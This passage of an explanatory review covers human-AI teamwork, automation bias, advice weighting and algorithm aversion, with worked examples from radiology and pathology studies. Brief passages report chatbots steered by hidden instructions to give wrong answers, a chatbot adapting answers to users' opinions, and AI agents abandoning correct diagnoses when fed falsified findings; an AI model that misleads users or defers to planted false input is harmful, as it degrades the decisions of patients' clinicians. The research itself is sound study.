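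The newer result depends on the 171 effects, about 9% of the total, that came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Pairs came closer to complementarity when the person and the AI did different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their small gain could have been due to chance. Neither result shows that dividing the work caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

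AI agents also did most of the reviewing for the 2026 synthesis. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the papers, and GPT-6 Astra read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, repeat a sample of the work. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and in a sample of 30 papers it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers say larger independent checks are still necessary.

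### The arithmetic of 100 scans

The example of the radiologist and the labelled scan can show why it is so hard for a person and an AI together to beat the better of the two. Suppose that the radiologist alone is right on 80 of 100 scans and the AI on 90, and that their errors are independent, so that neither is more likely to be wrong on a scan the other gets wrong. Both are then right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of scans.

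| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Radiologist wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The pair can gain or lose only on the 26 scans where they disagree. Suppose the radiologist follows the label in a share *q* of these disagreements, but can't tell good advice from bad, so *q* is the same whether the label is right or wrong. The number of correct decisions is

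72 + 18*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 80 + 10*q*.

Tossing a coin gives 85. The best possible result is 90, which requires the radiologist to follow the label every time and add nothing.

The radiologist has to override the label selectively to do better than 90. Compared with always following the label, each correct override adds one correct decision and each wrong override removes one. So the pair beats the AI only if more than half of the overrides are right. Random overrides would be right only 8 times in 26, or 31%.

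Some skill at telling wrong labels from right ones is not enough either. A radiologist who overrides 6 of the 8 wrong labels and 6 of the 18 right ones gets 72 + 12 + 6 = 90, the same as the AI alone. Overriding only 3 of the right labels raises the total to 93. To beat the AI alone, the radiologist has to be more than 18/8 = 2.25 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one.

This threshold rises steeply as the AI improves. With independent errors, it equals the odds that the AI is right divided by the odds that the person is right, here 9 ÷ 4. If the AI were right on 98% of scans, the threshold would be 49 ÷ 4, or about 12. A radiologist who caught three-quarters of the AI's errors would then have to reject no more than about 6% of its correct labels to meet the threshold. A better AI can therefore make complementarity harder to achieve, even if the radiologist is just as careful.

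The radiologist's and the AI's errors may not be independent, because a faint tumour is hard for both to see. If the radiologist were also wrong on all 10 scans that the AI gets wrong, even perfect discrimination could not raise the pair above 90 correct. The most accurate AI is therefore not always the best partner, and a designer should also look at which cases it gets wrong.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version of this rule. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer that both gave, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's correct overrides of the AI outnumber the wrong ones. They then examined seven medical studies in which doctors gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then decided. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal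 studies and simulated in the others. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
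| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the four studies where the AI was better than the doctors, fewer than half of the doctors' overrides were right, and the pair did worse than the AI alone. In the three studies where the doctors were at least as good as the AI, the pair did better than either alone. The spinal X-ray result is the most impressive, but it comes from only seven orthopaedists, who sometimes improved their answers even when the AI had agreed with them.

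Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. But in their knee MRI data, radiologists kept their own answer 91% of the time when only they were right and 84% of the time when only the AI was right. Their problem was that they could hardly tell when the AI was right, not that they were giving in to it.

### Radiologists who combined the evidence badly

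A larger experiment looked at why professionals fail to combine the two sources. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI prediction, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave the probability of each condition but had no access to the clinical history.

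Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors test further only when they suspect something, so the researchers could not get the right answers from patients' records. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists instead. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists.

The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. CheXpert, the AI, scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's own estimate and the AI's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not.

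They failed to use it. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap between their estimates and the prediction by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. It also made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average included both gains and losses. The AI helped when it gave a probability near zero or when the radiologist was unsure. It reduced accuracy when it gave a mid-range probability or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. On average, someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with more of it.

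Agarwal and colleagues traced the harm to two mistakes. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition. On this scale, a person using Bayes' rule adds the weight of the new evidence to their own estimate. The radiologists acted as if they multiplied the AI's evidence by about 0.26 and their own by 0.88 before adding the two, so they gave the AI far too little weight.

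The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both they and the AI had used the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition, the radiologist estimates 60% and the AI predicts 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the AI's prediction seems to support the diagnosis. If it were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by (0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, and raise the radiologist's estimate from 60% to 85%. With the weights the researchers found, the estimate would rise to about 67%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, the radiologist has already counted it. The AI's lower estimate then suggests that the shadow is less worrying than the radiologist thought, so the radiologist's estimate should probably fall.

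In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although the researchers calculated that they should have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this by itself, because the radiologists would still have moved their estimates in the right direction and improved them, just not by enough.

The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, the cost of the radiologist's time and the harm of a missed diagnosis. They focused on airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. If missing it cost less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If a miss were very costly, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases were best read by a radiologist with the AI's help.

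This advice applies to those radiologists using that tool. With the AI, 48% of them were more accurate. They had written instructions and 50 examples of its output but no feedback on their own decisions, so training might improve how they use it. A language model that can discuss the scan may also produce different mistakes from a classifier that shows a single probability.

### When the machine should advise, decide or stay out

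The designer can now compare the person, the machine and the pair on the same cases. If the law or the hospital's own policy requires a doctor to decide, the relevant comparison is between the pair and the doctor alone, and the pair has usually done better. Otherwise, the pair has to beat whichever of the person and the machine does better alone, either by being more accurate or by causing less harm through its errors.

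The best choice may differ from one kind of case to another. Suppose the AI labels 70 of the 100 scans with high confidence and gets 68 of them right, while the radiologist gets 56 right. On the other 30 scans, its confidence is low and it gets 22 right, while the radiologist gets 24. Overall, the AI gets 90 right and the radiologist 80. If the AI decides the high-confidence cases and the radiologist reads the others unaided, the hospital gets 68 + 24 = 92 right. Nobody has to judge whether to trust a label, because the AI's confidence sorts the cases beforehand. The method fails if the AI is as accurate as the radiologist on the low-confidence cases, or if its high-confidence labels are often wrong.

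The machine should decide alone on the kinds of case where it is more accurate than people and their overrides are wrong at least as often as they are right. Its severe errors also have to be rare enough for the hospital to accept without a second reader. The hospital needs enough diseased patients in the test to measure how often an AI misses disease, because an AI tested on very few of them can look safe when it has had few chances to miss anything.

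People should decide alone in cases where they are more accurate without the AI's advice. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists were more accurate without the AI's prediction mainly when the AI was uncertain.

Advice is worth trying where the person and the AI can each correct the other. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests asking which of them has relevant information that the other lacks. A radiologist who knows that a patient had surgery last year has a good reason to override an AI that sees only the scan. The reason is weaker if the radiologist only has a different feeling about the same image. But designers should show advice routinely only if the people who will use it do better with it than either they or the AI would alone, or make fewer of the errors that matter most.

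## Anticipating that people accept wrong advice

A radiologist may accept a wrong AI label on a scan that they would have read correctly alone. No AI system is always right, so the hospital has to expect some of these errors and estimate how common they will be before it shows radiologists the labels. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, or to stop looking because the system has flagged nothing. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits.

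### Cockpits and two kinds of error

By the 1990s, aircraft computers planned routes, detected faults and did much of the flying. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for this automation to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked with NASA, suspected that it also created new errors, and distinguished two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem that the system failed to flag. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

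Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an aid during a simulated flight task with people who did not. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, each of 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. There were 100 of these events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

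Half the students also had a computer that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and recommended the wrong response to another 6. The researchers told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always correct.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same 6. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong recommendations, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all 6.

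The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. On the 88 events the computer got right, it raised correct responses from 71.9 to 83.0. On the 12 it got wrong, it lowered them from about 11.8 to 5.6. Students therefore gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event the computer got right and lost about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. At those rates, the computer would stop helping once it was wrong about 20% of the time.

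These students did not think the computer was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They rated the task as difficult as the other students did, reported as much effort and followed the target no better. They may have saved effort by not checking the gauges, but there was no sign that they used it for anything else.

Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which they could make either kind of error. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to remember warning signs that had not appeared. Designers who ask users why they followed a recommendation may therefore hear about evidence that never existed.

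In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the habit of checking a system too little because it usually works, and that attention is central to both. Their account fits the omission errors well, because people have no reason to look at a gauge when the system raises no alert.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Most recent experiments have studied commission errors, which are easier to produce because the researcher only has to plant wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked on the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

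| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the last 40 mammograms right, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced group would have got about 62% right, the middle group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. The first two groups would have done better by copying, because they rejected some good suggestions and accepted some bad ones.

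The table does not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues compared them with right suggestions and reported no readings made without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have been right only 40% of the time, the same results would mean a gain of about 40 points and a loss of about 20.

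A more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), has the same limitation. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, alongside their usual sources. One group saw the recommendations unchanged, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

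Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. The AI training did not prevent the errors, but the trial doesn't show that it was useless, because there was no untrained group.

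The physicians did not have to use ChatGPT, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Making AI advice optional may therefore offer little protection against wrong advice. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested ways of reducing the errors, including colour-coded signals of the AI's confidence.

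### Comparisons with unaided judgement

To tell how much advice helps people and how much it harms them, a researcher also has to measure how they perform without it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had steered towards right or wrong answers with hidden instructions. Those with the chatbot used it on more than half of the puzzles.

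Compared with people working alone, people in the first experiment were 25 percentage points more accurate with a chatbot that was right and 15 points less accurate with one that was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, a chatbot would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. People could therefore gain on average from a chatbot that was wrong more often than right, so average accuracy is a poor way to detect whether people accept wrong advice.

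Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answer was wrong. In De Neys's experiments on base rates, people who gave the wrong answer still felt some doubt, a safeguard that the chatbot seems to have weakened.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a defined task to a tool such as a calculator. They propose a theory in which AI is a "System 3" that people use alongside fast and slow thinking. Their measurements do not depend on the theory, and would look much the same if people had simply copied the answers.

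Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with help from an image-analysis network that the researchers had trained on breast cancer slides. The network was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

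Without time pressure, the experts' estimates were on average 11.7 percentage points from the right answer with the aid, compared with 13.6 without it. But laboratories also care whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert moved to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches corrected 29 wrong judgements but overturned 38 right ones.

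Those 38 cases make up about 7% of the 560, in line with earlier medical studies that found 6 to 11%. The figure looks small beside the results for mammograms partly because the 560 estimates include all the cases in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone, while the last column for the radiologists covers only wrong suggestions.

Some of the 38 reversals may also be noise. Someone who estimates 24% one day might estimate 27% a fortnight later without any advice. The experts always worked alone first, and no group did the task unaided both times, so we can't tell how many judgements would have reversed without the AI.

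*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that contradicted it and could then change their answer. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both samples rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment covered only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, so it could not detect people who stopped looking because the system gave no alert.

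### Time pressure and expertise

Time pressure did not make the pathologists more likely to give up a right judgement for wrong advice, but when they did, their errors were larger. Half of their estimates had a ten-second countdown, and wrong advice overturned a right judgement 19 times in 280 both with and without it. In those cases, the average estimate was 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

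To see why, Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway and scores 0.5. A score of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its figure. The average rose modestly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. With only 19 overturned judgements in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a change in how often they occurred.

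In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a good chatbot was more useful under time pressure because it made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying. A bad chatbot still made people less accurate. Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting earlier studies, one finding that people relied more on automation when short of time and another finding that they relied less. They add that time pressure in a clinic comes from a long list of cases rather than a clock on the screen. A hospital would learn more from testing its radiologists at the end of a full day than from giving them ten seconds per scan.

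Experience seems to help, but not enough. The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to Inside Precision Medicine, resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with them. Among the pathologists, reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, or by 0.18 from the least to the most experienced.

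Highly skilled people may lose the most from wrong advice, because they have more right answers to give up. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. An average over all the readers would have hidden the harm to the best ones.

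*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. The survey suggests that many of these workers had no reason to check the advice, which may explain some results but can't explain the errors of radiologists reading mammograms.

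### Why people follow wrong advice

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, attribute automation bias to missed cues, a belief that the system is superior and a preference for mental shortcuts. They note that its size depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Other explanations are that people share responsibility with the machine, and that chatbots write so fluently that their errors sound right. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

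*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that effort matters. The researchers asked 2,784 people online to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the figures. Each participant saw ten tables, and four of the last seven came with a wrong figure. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the rest also had to find and type the right one.

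People who had to supply the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in a fuller statistical model. The extra work made people more willing to accept the figures they were shown. A hospital that requires radiologists to justify disagreeing with the AI, but not agreeing with it, should expect the same effect.

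People also accepted errors that they couldn't recognise. They caught 82% of the figures with a misprint and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. No group worked without suggestions, so people might have made some of those errors anyway.

Rewards for accuracy did not stop people from accepting wrong advice in two studies, which suggests that saving effort may not be their only reason for accepting it. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and gave feedback after each puzzle. Performance improved,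 but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. Shaw and Nave think the payments and feedback may have somewhat weakened people's surrender to the chatbot, but they introduced both together and so could not tell which had any effect.

The evidence on authority is weaker. People with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more wrong emissions figures than sceptics did, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers. These are correlations, so some other difference between the groups could explain them. Beck and colleagues tried to create different impressions of competence by making the first three suggestions all right for some people and all wrong for others, but this did not affect how people handled the rest. Students in Skitka's study underestimated how reliable their computer was and still followed its wrong advice.

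If people check less because they feel that someone or something else is responsible, making them accountable should help. Mosier and colleagues tried this with their pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews followed wrong automated advice (commission errors) and missed problems the automation did not flag (omission errors) as often as people working alone. Training that warned people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because someone who has learned to distrust instructions still needs a reason to check for problems when no instruction appears.

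Fluent writing is the least tested explanation for why people accept wrong advice. Shaw and Nave suggest that people stop reasoning when answers are fast, fluent and apparently authoritative, and NEJM Clinician describes doctors' vulnerability to plausible errors as a "fluency trap". Testing this would require giving people the same wrong advice in polished and clumsy wording, which none of these experiments did. People can accept wrong advice without fluent writing, since the students followed short on-screen prompts and the radiologists followed a single category, but fluency might make the problem worse.

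### Is it a separate bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study medical diagnosis, object that trials like the one with ChatGPT show the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads an error in a textbook or hears one from a colleague will also make worse diagnoses. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the registered plan for that trial, treats a wider gap between the two groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the gap would appear even if doctors treated a machine's advice the same way as a person's.

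An experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the objection. According to Roy and colleagues, the experimenters gave clinicians the same advice, all written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI and the rest as from a human expert. Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate, and the label made no difference. Anchoring would produce this result whatever the source of the anchor, and so would ordinary respect for expert opinion.

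Skitka's experiment seems to support the other side, but it compared students who had a computer with students who had no helper of any kind. The abstract of *Automation* describes automation bias as unique to automated settings because students with the computer missed events that those without it noticed. This difference rules out general carelessness, but students who relied on a human lookout might have missed the same events when the lookout failed to call out.

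Another argument is that accepting some wrong advice is rational. In the example of the 100 scans, a radiologist who could not tell correct labels from wrong ones did best by always following the more accurate AI, even though this overturned 8 correct judgements. An experiment would count each of those 8 as a commission error.

Experiments may also lead people to trust an AI more than its later accuracy justifies. Suppose a radiologist in the mammogram study began by thinking every level of AI accuracy equally likely, then saw that the first ten suggestions were right. By Laplace's rule of succession, the radiologist should expect the next one to be right with probability 11/12, or about 92%. But only 70% of the remaining suggestions were right.

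The time that checking takes also matters. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong on 10 scans in 100, checking all of them takes 200 minutes and catches 5 errors, or one every 40 minutes. If it is wrong on only 2, the same 200 minutes catches one error. That may be too long to spend on catching a misfiled form, but few hospitals would think it too long for a missed tumour.

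These arguments defend the radiologists better than they defend the students in the flight task. The students knew that the gauges were always right and the computer was not, so however accurate they thought the computer was, they had no reason to follow it over a gauge they had read. They could only defend not reading the gauge, and skipping it did not improve their tracking of the target. Pathologists who moved about halfway to the AI's figure have a stronger case. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give an independent, well-meant adviser about half the weight, and that people usually give advice only about 30%.

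To separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of automation, researchers could give some participants no advice, others a wrong recommendation from an AI, and others the same recommendation from a colleague. They would describe the AI and the colleague as equally accurate. Suppose accuracy is 80% without advice, 60% with the colleague's wrong advice and 55% with the AI's. Of the 25 points lost with the AI, 20 would be due to wrong advice from any source and 5 would be specific to automation.

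A study comparing how people respond to wrong advice from two sources would have to present the advice the same way in both groups. Roy and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested AI agents, programs that use tools to complete a task, in place of doctors. They gave the agents false findings about medical images. The agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave up a right answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a remark from a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The remark arrived as ordinary text, while the tool's finding arrived as structured data and only if the agent requested it. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the source or the format made the difference.

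The same comparison could test whether reliance is rational. If the researchers told one group that the adviser was right 60% of the time and another group 95%, rational participants in the second group would follow the adviser much more often. If both groups followed it equally often, they would be showing a bias, even if the more accurate adviser improved their results. An experimenter could also study omission errors by comparing an AI that fails to flag a problem with a human assistant who fails to mention it.

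The result would affect what a hospital should change. If people follow a colleague's wrong advice as often as the AI's, renaming the AI or warning staff about machines is unlikely to help, and the hospital should make the advice more accurate or its errors easier to spot. If the AI's wrong advice does more harm than a colleague's, changing how the screen describes the system might reduce the difference. If staff follow good and bad advisers equally often, they need to know how often the system is right on cases like the current one.

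## Anticipating that people reject good advice or follow only what suits them

A hospital may get little benefit from correct AI labels even if it protects its radiologists against wrong ones. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists acted as if they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. People often discount advice in this way, especially when it contradicts them, and accept advice that fits what they already believe. A chatbot that adapts its answers to the user's opinion can make this selectivity worse.

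### How far people move towards advice

To measure how much people use advice, psychologists ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a radiologist first puts the chance of disease at 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the radiologist settles on 46%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (46 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues scored their pathologists this way. Someone who averaged the two estimates would score 0.5, as Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio note in *Paying due heed to others' opinions* (2019). Moving away from the advice gives a weight below 0, and overshooting it gives a weight above 1, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts such cases at perhaps less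 than 5%.

People usually give too much weight to their own view, a habit that *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) called egocentric discounting. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey et al., 2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found an average of 0.39. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who seemed good.

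Discounting advice increases error most when the adviser is much more accurate than the person, as an AI system may be. Suppose a pathologist's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells have a typical error of 20 points, an adviser's have a typical error of 10, and the two sets of errors are independent and average out to zero. If the pathologist gives the advice a weight *w*, the mean squared error of the final estimate is (1 − *w*)² × 20² + *w*² × 10². With a weight of 0.3, the typical error falls from 20 points to about 14. Copying the adviser would reduce it to 10, and the best weight, 0.8, would reduce it to about 9. If the adviser were only as accurate as the pathologist, a weight of 0.3 would give an error of 15.2 points, slightly more than the 14.1 from simple averaging.

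Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discounted it more. An AI system may therefore influence a radiologist least when the radiologist has made a large error. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007), people with several advisers gained substantially from the advice, but less than they could have, because they used it in a self-centred way.

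Some of this caution may be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, acknowledges that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but notes that trusting too easily outside the laboratory can have very bad consequences. Unlike a salesman, an adviser in a laboratory has no reason to mislead anyone. A hospital can't assume that its staff will treat a commercial AI system like a disinterested colleague.

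The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it can't measure how agreement affects people. Its average can also mislead. If half the users ignore the advice and half adopt it fully, the average weight is 0.5, although nobody combined the advice with their own estimate. According to *Seeking advice*, averaging is usually the most successful strategy, but people only sometimes combine opinions.

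### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) ran five experiments on whether people would use a statistical model that forecast better than they did. In some, participants predicted how well business students would do, using the students' application data. Each participant first saw the results of the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither. Then they chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, and concluded that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

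Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found what looked like the opposite. In one experiment, people estimated someone's weight from a photograph, saw a piece of advice and estimated again. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from people. The researchers found similar results for forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. They called this algorithm appreciation.

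Differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants had watched the model make mistakes, while Logg's had seen only its advice. Logg's participants also mostly compared the algorithm with another person. When she and her colleagues had people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People may therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but still favor their own judgment over the algorithm's.

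In another of Logg's experiments, national security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann reported in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a joke, than with tasks that seemed to depend on facts.

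People can also react badly to a machine that has made no visible mistake. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with a repeated game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, until the partners learned they were playing a bot. This suggests that telling people the truth about a system can reduce its benefits, although the experiment used a game and not a decision aid.

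People's aversion to a decision aid after seeing it make a mistake is a serious problem, because even a good aid will make mistakes. If an AI system is right on 90% of scans, the chance of at least one error is 65% in the first 10 scans (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% in the first 20. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time and stops using the system after its first error will almost certainly abandon a more accurate adviser within a day or two. Hospitals could tell radiologists beforehand how often the system is likely to be wrong and how that compares with their own error rate.

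People also accept advice more readily when they have some control over the result. In 2018 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who could adjust a model's forecasts slightly were much more willing to use the model than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Letting people make larger adjustments made little difference. Allowing only small adjustments may therefore achieve most of the gain in acceptance while limiting the damage from bad adjustments. This suits numerical forecasts better than a choice between "normal" and "suspicious", where any change reverses the answer.

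### Officials and judges who use advice selectively

Average reliance can also look reasonable when people follow advice about some groups and reject advice about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands by asking participants to make hypothetical decisions about teachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In a study of 904 people, participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, which the researchers called selective adherence. The effect was no stronger for the algorithm than for the expert, so the problem seems to lie in how people use advice from any source.

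They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. The study came shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence may return as memories fade. But the experiment can't rule out that civil servants differ from the general public.

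In many American states, judges see a score that predicts how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of such scores in sentencing. Judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

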